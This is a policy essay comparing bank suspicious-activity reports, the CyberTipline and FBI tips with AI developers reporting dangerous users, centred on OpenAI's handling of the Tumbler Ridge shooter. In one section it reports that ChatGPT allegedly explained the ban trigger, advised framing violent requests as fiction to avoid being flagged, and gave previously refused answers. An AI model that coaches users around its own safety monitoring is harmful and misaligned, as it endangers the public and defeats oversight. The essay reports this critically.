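A high volume of reports can still lead to poor handling. An internal FBI review in 2016 found that field offices had become desensitized to possible terrorist threats because so many reports were hoaxes, false accusations or about people with mental health problems. An operator who has taken hundreds of false alarms will tend to expect the next call to be another. Field office staff also told the inspector general that reviewing old assessments while handling new ones was a heavy burden.

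The FBI could test the two explanations by having experienced agents reread a random sample of closed tips without knowing the original decisions. If overload is the main cause, wrongly closed tips should be more common on the busiest days, such as those after a mass shooting. If handling is the main cause, errors should be about as common on quiet days and should cluster around particular operators, supervisors or offices. Because real threats are rare, the bureau could also place realistic test calls on busy and quiet shifts and count how many reach a field office.

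The inspector general found marked differences between offices. Some dealt with their deficient assessments fully and on time, while others did nothing for more than a year. This suggests that poor handling caused the delays, unless the slow offices also had the heaviest caseloads. When auditors asked the FBI's counterterrorism officials why some offices had failed to act, the officials said they did not know and did not need to find out.

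## Mandatory reports from banks and online platforms

Federal law requires banks and online platforms in the United States to report some of their customers' activity, whereas the people who warned the FBI about Nikolas Cruz did so voluntarily. These mandatory reporting systems are the closest parallels to a legal duty on AI developers to report dangerous users.

### What a bank must report

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it suspects that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade reporting rules, or that the transaction has no lawful purpose. It must also report a transaction that is unusual for the customer and has no reasonable explanation, according to GAO's 2009 audit, *Bank Secrecy Act*. The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

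At large banks, software first screens each transaction by comparing it with the customer's profile and history. Staff investigate the resulting alerts, and a compliance officer decides which to report. Banks must also file a currency transaction report on any cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it seems suspicious.

Firms that fail to report suspicious activity can face large penalties. In 2004 regulators fined Riggs Bank $25 million for serious violations of the act, and the bank later pleaded guilty to crimes that included repeated failures to file SARs. AmSouth Bank forfeited $40 million the same year and paid another $10 million in penalties. In fiscal 2025 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects the reports, imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties on three firms, including TD Bank, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*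 (2026).

A bank takes almost no risk by filing a report. Federal law protects it from lawsuits by the customers it reports and forbids it to tell them about the report. Banks have reported innocent people, including Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, and regulators don't fine them for it.

### How many bank reports matter

Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed about 163,000 SARs in 2000 and 649,000 in 2007. They filed 2.19 million in 2025, according to *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars. Casinos, money-transfer businesses and other firms brought that year's total to 4.1 million. FinCEN gives a total of 4.8 million for fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. Calendar 2025 and fiscal 2025 overlap by nine months, so the dates alone can't explain the gap of 700,000.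 The two totals probably measure different things.

Few investigations start with one of these reports. Of the cases the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025, 11.7% began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act. SARs made up 89.3% of those filings, so about one case in ten began with a SAR. The Cato Institute (2026), which argues that the reports are losing value, mistakenly attributed the full 11.7% to SARs.

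Far more often, a SAR adds to a case that investigators already have. In about 71% of the tax agency's new cases, the main suspect appeared in at least one SAR. Police reports to the FBI followed the same pattern.

FinCEN also lists how many SARs filed in fiscal 2025 named people the FBI was investigating in five programs, including terrorism, drug trafficking and financial crime. The total is about 20,000, or one SAR in 240, and only 636 of those concerned international terrorism. Most SARs are therefore about people the FBI isn't currently pursuing under these programs. These figures understate the reports' usefulness, because other agencies also use SARs and a report may become relevant years later.

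Official measures of satisfaction are less informative. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 people who search the database, 91% called the information valuable, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. Respondents were also rating the whole database, which can be valuable even if most of its reports are not.

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks and wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 banks about the suspicious activity reports (SARs) they filed in 2017. Among those that kept track, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about 4% of its SARs. This figure may understate how many reports investigators use, because they can use a report without contacting the bank.

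GAO's latest review, from December 2024, found that law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of the automatic cash reports filed from 2014 through 2023, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). That figure covers only access through FinCEN's portal. In fiscal 2025, agencies with other forms of access ran about 96% of all searches of Bank Secrecy Act data, so the true share was probably higher. Congress could also easily reduce the number of reports by raising the $10,000 threshold, which dates from 1972. GAO calculated that adjusting it for inflation would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports each year since 2014.

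Banks seldom learn which of their reports were useful. GAO's 2019 *Bank Secrecy Act* review found that the Treasury and some law enforcement agencies measured results, such as how many reports led to investigations, but did not regularly share those results with banks. Three years later, GAO found that FinCEN itself received little data from law enforcement agencies on how they used the reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). Police officers who filed terrorism reports also complained that they got little feedback.

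### How heavier fines can make reports useless

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, the economist Előd Takáts (2006) showed how fining banks for failing to report, but not for reporting needlessly, could backfire. In his model, a bank pays to monitor a transaction and gets an informative but sometimes wrong signal that the transaction is suspicious or normal. The bank then decides whether to report it, at a small additional cost. The bank can't convey how suspicious the transaction is, so the government sees only whether the bank filed a report. The government investigates some transactions and fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report.

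A bank that wants to keep its costs down will therefore report a transaction whenever

probability of laundering × probability that the government proves it × fine > cost of reporting

Suppose that 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. Then 8.3% of the suspicious-looking transactions are laundering, compared with 0.11% of the normal-looking ones. Suppose also that a report costs $100 and that the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering.

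If the fine is above about $24,000, the bank gains by reporting the suspicious-looking transactions, though the fine must be somewhat higher to make monitoring worthwhile too. Above about $1.8 million, the bank also gains by reporting the normal-looking ones, so it reports everything. The share of its reports that concern laundering then drops from 8.3% to 1%, which is no better than the government would do by picking transactions at random.

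Takáts called this "crying wolf". As fines rise in the model, prosecutions first increase and then fall back to the level expected with no reporting. Society ends up worse off than if there were no fines, because banks still pay to monitor and report. Real banks see many degrees of suspicion, so their reports would lose value gradually.

In the model, the government investigates harder when laundering becomes more harmful, which already makes a bank more likely to be caught failing to report. Fines should therefore fall as the threat grows, but the United States raised them after September 11. Takáts proposed lower fines, a fine-free period for banks with good reporting records, and a fee for each report. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole, so each bank would still have a reason to file less. Technology that makes reports cheaper has the opposite effect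 of a fee and encourages banks to report too much.

The crying-wolf argument relies heavily on the assumption that the government can't tell one report from another. A real SAR names people and describes what they did, so an investigator who searches for a suspect's name loses little if the database also holds a million irrelevant names. Crying wolf therefore does more damage when officials read incoming reports to find new suspects than when they look up people they already suspect. Most of the recorded use of bank SARs is to look up existing suspects, which may explain why investigators value the database even though so few reports start a case. Such searches are little help against an attacker whom nobody suspects yet.

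### Whether banks cry wolf

Takáts's evidence was that US banks filed more SARs every year from 1996 to 2004, while money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and declined. Estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly constant. This fits his model, but prosecutors' priorities also changed after September 11, and national totals can't separate the two explanations.

In 2005, FinCEN warned that banks were becoming convinced that the way to avoid trouble was to file more reports, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But by 2009 it was telling GAO that its own analysis had found little evidence of such defensive filing.

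GAO's interviews for the 2009 audit were also mixed. Most of the banks that filed relatively few SARs said they sometimes filed defensively, to avoid criticism from examiners. Some of the banks that filed more said they generally did not. If both groups were right, many banks filed defensively, but those filings were a small share of all reports, because the 31 largest banks alone filed 44% of the total.

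Filings by the largest banks rose 42% between 2004 and 2005, just after the Riggs and AmSouth penalties, then grew by only 2% and 5% in the next two years. The penalties probably caused some of that jump, but better monitoring software was spreading at the same time, and a bank that fears penalties may also find real crimes it had been overlooking.

Better evidence comes from Italy, where a government unit rates the risk of every report. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared inspected banks with similar uninspected ones, using data on 736 banks from 2012 and 2013. Inspections led banks to file about 18% more reports. High-risk and low-risk reports both increased, and the high-risk share did not change significantly. Nearly all the effect came from inspections that ended in disciplinary action.

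This is evidence against crying wolf, with some reservations. The researchers worked for the two authorities that carried out the inspections. They also found that banks labeled a larger share of their own reports high-risk after an inspection, though the government's ratings showed no such change. The banks may have believed their reports had improved, or they may have wanted to look diligent. The disciplinary action was sometimes only a letter of reprimand. Takáts's model predicts that mild pressure improves reporting, so we can't infer from these results how banks would respond to a $50 million fine.

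Another Italian study, *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), reached a less favorable conclusion. It examined the years after 2009, when Italy began to rely more on bankers' own judgment of risk, and concluded that false positives had probably increased, while banks missed fewer real cases and deterred more laundering. It inferred the fall in missed cases from a theoretical model, since nobody can count undetected laundering. If this is right, some false positives may be acceptable in exchange for deterrence, which Takáts's model leaves out.

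Recent US reforms have mainly reduced paperwork. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that they did not have to document every decision not to file a SAR, or conduct a separate review after each filing to see whether the activity had continued. They also said that a transaction close to the $10,000 cash threshold was not by itself a reason to file. *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that FinCEN credits deregulation with $10 billion in savings. These changes should remove some of the most pointless reports, but banks still face heavy penalties for failing to report and none for over-reporting. The latest annual figures cover a period too early to show any effect.

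### The CyberTipline

Online platforms report to the CyberTipline, run since 1998 by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). US companies must report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it on their services. Since 2024, they have also had to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes. The law does not require companies to search for any of this, though many do. NCMEC tries to work out where the user is and makes the report available to the police there.

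Much of the searching is automatic. Software can reduce any image or video to a hash, a short code that identifies it. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to a shared list, which held more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The 78 companies that use the list can recognize a known image without anyone looking at it.

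The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, according to the advocacy group Fight the New Drug. Part of the drop came from a new feature that lets companies bundle reports of the same viral content. In 2025 the total was 21.3 million, of which the public sent about 170,000. Five companies sent more than three-quarters of the reports that came from companies. NCMEC flagged more than 53,000 reports, or about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

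The share of the rest that police could act on is harder to determine. NCMEC says it referred more than 18.8 million reports to law enforcement in 2025 and classed more than 4.5 million as "informational" because they lacked detail or concerned viral images. These figures add up to more than the number of reports received, so they don't yield a reliable share. For 2022, NCMEC put the actionable share at 49%. In 2025, more than 10% of company reports lacked enough information to show where the offense took place.

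New legal duties to report can quickly change the number of reports. In 2025, reports of enticement rose 158% and reports of child trafficking rose 323%. NCMEC attributes much of the increase to the 2024 law that made these reports mandatory. A similar law for AI developers would probably also produce a surge of reports, which would be weak evidence of whether misuse was increasing.

AI-related reports grew even faster, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. But Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning data used to train AI models, and none of them contained information that police could act on. A later version of the page, NCMEC's *Generative AI*, gives the 2025 total as more than 400,000, apparently without Amazon's reports. Of these 400,000, about 133,000 included no explanation of how AI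 was involved. About 182,000 concerned users who had made or possessed AI-generated abuse images, or had tried to make them. Only about 3,000 concerned other uses, such as exploitation through chat.

AI companies were also among the worst at reporting where offenses took place. More than half of the 2025 reports from Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI lacked the information needed to determine a location, as did more than half of Amazon's. NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon and X.AI in early 2026, which suggests that the problem was partly how the companies filled in the form.

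### Why police struggle to rank the reports

Stanford researchers Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people who send, process or investigate CyberTipline reports. They concluded in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* that the large number of reports was only part of the problem. An officer may have two reports that each describe a user who uploaded one illegal image, and be unable to tell from them which will lead to a man who is abusing a child and which will lead nowhere.

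In one case, a report of a single uploaded image led to the arrest of five people, including a man who was selling his own son for abuse. A former officer recalled that police regularly investigated such reports when there were fewer of them. A detective on one of the 61 regional task forces may now be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, which is eight or nine every working day.

An estimated 5% to 7.6% of reports to these task forces lead to an arrest. That is high compared with terrorism-related SARs, fewer than 5% of which led even to an investigation. Still, many interviewees believed police would find more abusers if they could fully investigate every report.

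Companies could make reports easier to rank by completing the form properly. Many leave fields blank or don't mark an image as a meme, so officers spend hours on pictures that people shared as a joke or in outrage. Some companies hesitate to interpret what they report. One officer kept receiving reports that listed several password changes, which he took as a sign that someone had hacked the account. He said he could safely have given these reports lower priority if the company had told him it suspected hacking. But a platform employee worried that a wrong guess in a report could damage a later prosecution. Officers praised one company that included detailed assessments and advised police to verify them.

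The law makes automatic reports harder to use. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that police need a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the company has viewed it, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*. NCMEC also can't open the file if a company reports a hash match without looking at the image. Hash matching lets companies report so many images, but these limits slow down the people who must decide which reports are urgent.

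A 2016 ruling treated NCMEC as part of the government. NCMEC therefore avoids telling companies what to search for, because courts might then regard their searches as warrantless government searches and exclude the evidence. New companies have to learn good practice from each other. An employee of one told Grossman and colleagues, "It's best to over-report, that's what we think," and asked whether that was right.

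### Which one a chatbot conversation resembles

| | Known illegal image | Suspicious transaction | Conversation about violence or weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company detects | A match with a listed file | Activity that is unusual for the customer | Words that could express a plan, a fantasy or curiosity |
| Illegal in itself? | Yes | Often unclear | Usually not |
| Can software settle it? | Largely | No, it can only raise an alert | No, it can only raise an alert |
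| Does the company know who the customer is? | Often not | Yes | Often not |
| What police must still find out | Whether the user is abusing a child | Whether there was a crime | Whether the user means to act |

Judging a conversation about violence is mostly like judging a suspicious transaction. An AI company can't check conversations against a list of forbidden sentences, the way platforms check files against a hash list, because harmless users ask many of the same questions as attackers. Like a bank, the company has to judge what is normal for this user and whether there is an innocent explanation.

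Some conversations are closer to the case of the illegal image. If a user uploads known abuse material to a chatbot, hash matching works as it would on any other platform. OpenAI has said it reports all such material, including requests for it, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. A user who names a target and a date has also provided specific details police can check, like the written plan the grandmother found.

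Some CyberTipline reports also depend on judgment. A platform employee told the Stanford researchers that signs of sex trafficking can be "highly subjective", and that the company words those reports more cautiously than its reports of images. These reports are a better model for reports of violent conversations than the millions of image matches that make up most of the CyberTipline's totals.

Chatbot users often explain what they want and why, sometimes over many weeks, so a developer can learn more about their intentions than a bank, which sees a payment but not the reason for it. But a bank must verify its customers' identities, while a developer may have only an email address. A report that doesn't identify anyone can be as useless as the CyberTipline reports with no location.

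The incentive to over-report could be even stronger for AI developers than for banks if a law punished them only for failing to report. After an attack, police usually search the attacker's accounts, so they would almost certainly discover that a developer had known something and had not reported it. Suppose this would cost the developer $100 million in fines and lawsuits, and a report costs $100. By Takáts's reasoning, the developer should report any user whose chance of carrying out an attack is above one in a million. In the imaginary country with 100 plotters among 100 million people, the average person's chance is one in a million.

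Fear of losing customers would keep developers from over-reporting to some extent, much as Takáts's reporting fee would. Lawmakers could also judge a developer by whether it has a sound procedure for deciding what to report, rather than by each case it misses. The manual for US bank examiners already includes this approach for banks, but many bankers told GAO that they still filed unnecessary reports because they feared what examiners would say.

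## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting: when a developer should report a user

In June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. Employees reviewed the account and banned it. OpenAI did not tell the police, and no law required it to. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed an education assistant and five students at the town's secondary school before killing herself.

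### What OpenAI knew

Most of the confirmed facts come from OpenAI. The company's vice president of global policy wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that staff had banned the user for breaking OpenAI's rules. They had also considered referring her to the police, but decided against it because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting.

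The Wall Street Journal reported that people inside the company disagreed about the decision. Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, according to a summary by the technology site The Decoder. Some saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended a report, but company leaders decided against it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). The Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed it had considered a referral. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town by letter in April 2026 for not alerting the police, but did not mention that any employees had wanted to.

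If the Journal's account is right, some employees thought the case met OpenAI's existing standard. A more loosely worded standard might then have made no difference, because the same leaders would have applied it.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. Mother Jones published the first description of both accounts in September 2026. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that Mark Follman, the Mother Jones reporter, had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history.

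According to Follman, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT about the ban. The chatbot explained what had triggered the ban and suggested presenting violent content as fictional or hypothetical so that it would "never get flagged again". She did this and got answers that ChatGPT had at first refused to give. On the day of the attack, she asked about the timing of past school shootings. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described another media report alleging that ChatGPT had also advised her on 3D-printed weapons accessories.

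The Next Web's argument that detection worked and the failure came afterward is true only of the first account. OpenAI has not told Follman whether its systems ever flagged the second, so either they missed its conversations or they flagged them and nobody intervened. The ban may have made detection harder, because OpenAI lost track of a user it had judged dangerous enough to exclude, and she came back knowing what to avoid.

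Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police had more context than OpenAI did, because officers had already come to the family's home after Van Rootselaar started a fire while on drugs, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). She had also made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting in a mall, and had posted about guns on Reddit. A report of her conversations might have persuaded an officer to look at all of this together. But the police in Parkland had several warnings about Nikolas Cruz and did not follow them up.

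### The old threshold and the new one

A developer's referral threshold is the standard of evidence it requires before it tells the police about a user. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most*, an earlier statement of its policy, that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. The team could refer a case to the police if it found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy.

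O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user who "may not discuss the target, means, and timing of planned violence" might still pose a risk of imminent violence. She wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's current procedure. Software looks for signs of harmful activity, and trained staff then read the flagged conversations and their context. They dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. Investigators assess the risk using "structured criteria", which OpenAI has not specified, and consult mental health and behavioral experts on difficult cases. The company notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

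The rule therefore still includes the word "imminent", although it is the hardest part to judge. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that no attack was imminent in June 2025. The FBI has closed assessments of people who later attacked, which suggests that a strict reading of "imminent" would exclude many future attackers. OpenAI could refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria only by reading the word loosely. How loosely OpenAI reads it will affect the number of referrals more than the published wording does.

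Dropping the requirement for a known target, means and timing also has a drawback, because police can check these details. Tips about specific plans exposed most of the terrorist plots that the public helped to foil. When a referral lacks such details, police have to judge whether a person who writes violent fantasies will act on them.

OpenAI had begun revising its criteria with outside experts "several months" before O'Leary's letter, probably before the shooting. It could have applied the new criteria to users it had recently banned for violence, much as some FBI offices rechecked people whose assessments they had closed. O'Leary did not mention doing this. Rechecking banned accounts would take far less work than screening everyone more strictly, because the threat should be much more common among users reviewers had already banned for violence.

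Other developers have disclosed less. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, voluntarily reported two conversations to the police within six weeks, according to the AI commentator Brinsa (2026) in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. In one of them, in San Francisco, a user allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had published no threshold for either report. Google's statement after the Parkland shooting covered only how it responds to the police, not when it would contact them.

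### How many users OpenAI reports

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). For a rough comparison, Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, and that staff pushed for more while the legal team argued for users' privacy. At the new pace, OpenAI would make more than 800 referrals a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as before. The lower threshold probably explains much of the increase, though ChatGPT may also have gained users and the software may have improved.

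There is little evidence about the quality of these referrals. OpenAI said they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", but did not disclose how many had led to arrests or charges, or which agencies had received them. It linked to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida. No police force appears to have published its own assessment.

The other report concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who says OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

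If those dates are right, the police arrested him around June 20, before the quarter began, so his case cannot be one of the 200. The case does show that a referral can cross a border and reach officers who can act on it, but whether this referral stopped a murder is still in dispute. The lawyer's complaint about the missing replies also matters, because a question can look very different if the chatbot suggested it or the user had framed the exchange as a story.

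OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. That is about 700 a day, compared with roughly two a day to the police about violence. The gap is wide partly because someone has to decide what a user meant before OpenAI reports them for violence. The police made only 28 emergency requests for data in the same six months, so they seem to learn of most users reported for violence from OpenAI.

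OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including the number of referrals by country or how they turned out. The report would be most useful if it included the share of referrals that police found worth pursuing and the results of a second review of a random sample of cases that staff had decided not to refer.

### What wider reporting would involve

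Because ChatGPT has so many users, even a very accurate detector would flag a large number of harmless ones. The following estimate is for illustration and rests on these assumptions:

- ChatGPT has 800 million users a week, slightly below the figure in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, and software screens each of them once a week.
- One user in a million, or 800 people, is planning serious violence in any given week.
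- The software flags half of these planners and between 0.001% and 0.1% of everyone else.
- A reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag and works an eight-hour day.
- Reviewers report 80% of the planners they see to the police, along with 1% of the harmless users.

Under these assumptions, OpenAI would report about 46 real planners a day. The number of harmless people reported with them depends on how often the software wrongly flags someone.

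| Harmless users flagged each week | Harmless users flagged per day | Reviewers on duty each day | Harmless users reported to police per day | Precision of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 114,000 | 2,400 | 1,140 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 11,400 | 240 | 114 | 29% |
| 0.001% | 1,140 | 25 | 11 | 80% |

In the first row, police around the world would receive more than 400,000 mistaken reports a year. To reach the last row's total, which looks manageable, the software would have to avoid flagging 99.999% of harmless users every week, including novelists, gamers and people who are angry or ill.

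This looks optimistic given OpenAI's own figures. According to Platformer, the company estimated that 0.15% of users express suicidal intent in a given week and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million and 560,000 people. If the software mistook only 1% of the suicidal users for a danger to others, it would wrongly flag 12,000 people a week, more than the last row's total of 8,000.

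The people who review chats read disturbing material all day. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with it. Like tip-line operators, its members may get used to false alarms.

OpenAI makes about two referrals a day, far below even the total of 57 in the last row, so its reports may be quite precise. But if one user in a million is planning violence, 200 referrals in three months could cover at most a quarter of those people. The one-in-a-million rate is a guess, and many people who plan violence never mention it to a chatbot. Still, OpenAI could probably report more people without giving the police more referrals than they can read, provided reviewers choose the additional cases well.

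### The Canadian response and the lawsuits

Canada's government summoned OpenAI's executives in late February 2026. In the letter that followed the meeting, O'Leary promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the software's thresholds. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said the commitments "do not go far enough", according to The Next Web. A federal task force began to review how AI companies report threats. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported that British Columbia's attorney general asked Ottawa in September to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable.

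The mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old with severe brain injuries, sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors later filed 30 more, according to a press report republished by the law firm Edelson. Michigan Public (2026) reported that some of the April complaints also blame GPT-4o, the model Van Rootselaar used, and fault OpenAI for not acting on her second account.

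British Columbia sued OpenAI in September in a federal court in San Francisco. The province claims that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI has asked the US court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that a Canadian court should hear them because they involve local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools.

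OpenAI also refused to give the province the chat history, according to Weichel. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that British Columbia's privacy commissioner separately ordered the company to produce documents, and that OpenAI asked a court to review the order. To decide whether the company was careless, a judge or regulator would need to see both the conversations and the other accounts that staff reviewed that summer. If thousands of similar users harmed no one, the decision not to report Van Rootselaar would look more reasonable than it does when that account is viewed alone. The decision would be very hard to defend if the account was among the worst handful.

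The plaintiff in another lawsuit also claims OpenAI had notice, alleging that the company ignored three warnings about a dangerous user, including an internal flag for possible mass casualties, according to The Next Web. Software and outside complaints can both reveal a threat, but the company needs someone whose job is to combine the information from both.

### Whether developers should report more

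People who want a lower threshold or a legal duty to warn argue that OpenAI should not make this decision alone. The Next Web notes that the company's new rules are voluntary, that it can reverse them at any time, and that the executives who refused the first referral could refuse another. The possible harms are also very unequal, since a mistaken police visit can usually be explained and forgotten, while Tumbler Ridge lost eight people. The police can also do things a developer can't, such as check for guns in the home, talk to a school or find out whether an officer has met the user before.

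That argument works best for users like Van Rootselaar, whom several employees reportedly singled out as dangerous after reading what she wrote. It is weaker for reporting everyone the software flags. A law that punished developers for failing to report, but not for reporting too much, would encourage them to report users just to protect themselves. The police would then have to find users like Van Rootselaar among the additional reports.

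According to Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI defends a high threshold for reporting users on the grounds that excessive enforcement can distress people, for instance when police arrive unannounced, and raises privacy concerns. The Canadian privacy expert Sharon Bauer told the outlet that Canadian law very rarely allows disclosing personal information without consent, but makes an exception for an imminent risk of serious bodily harm. Developers therefore have a legal reason to keep the word "imminent" in their rules. A government that wanted earlier reports might have to change privacy law as well as impose a duty to report.

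Many users object to the monitoring itself. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the angry reaction when OpenAI disclosed that it scanned conversations and might pass some to the police. Critics have good reason to worry that a system built to catch killers could later serve other purposes, since fusion centers that governments set up after September 11 went on to monitor lawful protests. People also tell chatbots thoughts they might once have kept in a diary. If a government gained routine access to those conversations, it could learn far more about its citizens than it could from reports of people photographing bridges.

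People in crisis have the most to lose from a mistaken report. Someone who is psychotic or suicidal may say violent things without intending to hurt anyone, and a visit from armed officers can frighten them or turn dangerous. Reporting may also discourage them from confiding in the chatbot. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but it would also mean developers detect a smaller share of real threats, because they can report only what users type.

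A developer can also contact someone other than the police. OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's and says it may notify them of signs of acute distress without revealing the conversation. Parents know their child, and people interviewed in Britain about violent extremism preferred to involve the family before the police. But in October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the alerts had failed. Warning a parent would also be a poor substitute for a police referral if the parent might be a target, and Van Rootselaar's first victims were her mother and brother.

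On balance, the evidence favors reporting more of the users whom reviewers still consider dangerous after reading their conversations closely, and doing so before or when banning them. A ban alone is a poor compromise because it punishes the user and ends the conversations that could have shown whether the danger was growing, without alerting anyone who could check on the person.

### What developers can see of other kinds of misuse

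A shooter may plan alone and reveal the plan only in conversation. Fraud, propaganda and hacking usually also leave traces elsewhere, which give investigators more to compare. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously foreign. OpenAI's investigators matched some of this activity to a Facebook reply by a fraud network they had exposed in 2025. The network was still active after that exposure, which also shows the limits of banning accounts.

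OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scams and influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Several users posed as law firms, US officials or a dating agency, combining ChatGPT with social media accounts and other tools. OpenAI could see the text they asked for but needed outside evidence to learn where they used it and whether anyone believed it.

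CyberScoop noted that the February report contained no examples of hackers using ChatGPT directly to carry out attacks. An OpenAI official said the company knew of no case in which someone had used ChatGPT to run automated attacks, though several investigations were still open. Chinese hackers had reportedly used at least one other American model for heavily automated attacks on companies and governments. One developer's lack of known cases is weak evidence of how often people misuse AI for hacking, because attackers may prefer a rival's model or the developer may have missed them.

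Cyber misuse is in some ways easier to judge than a threat of violence. A developer can see the code a user asks for and sometimes the system it targets, and the victim can confirm that someone broke in. But a criminal may ask for the same code as a security tester who has permission to attack a network.

Biological and chemical misuse is harder to detect. A question about a pathogen or a toxic compound could come from a student, a vaccine researcher or a poisoner, and the developer usually can't see whether the person has a laboratory, materials or any skill. If the developer waits for an event that someone can confirm, that event may be an outbreak or a poisoning. A company that sells laboratory supplies might notice an odd order but know nothing about the conversations behind it. Neither company has much to report alone, but their combined information could be alarming. Gun shops and banks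 face the same difficulty, though the threat here is rarer and potentially much deadlier.

Developers also miss the pattern when a user splits a project between accounts or rival chatbots, because each account then contains only a few ordinary questions. OpenAI's failure to recognize one returning teenager suggests that a more careful person could do this fairly easily. Developers could share lists of banned users, but a mistaken ban would then shut a harmless person out of other services too, and many accounts have no verified name to match against a list.

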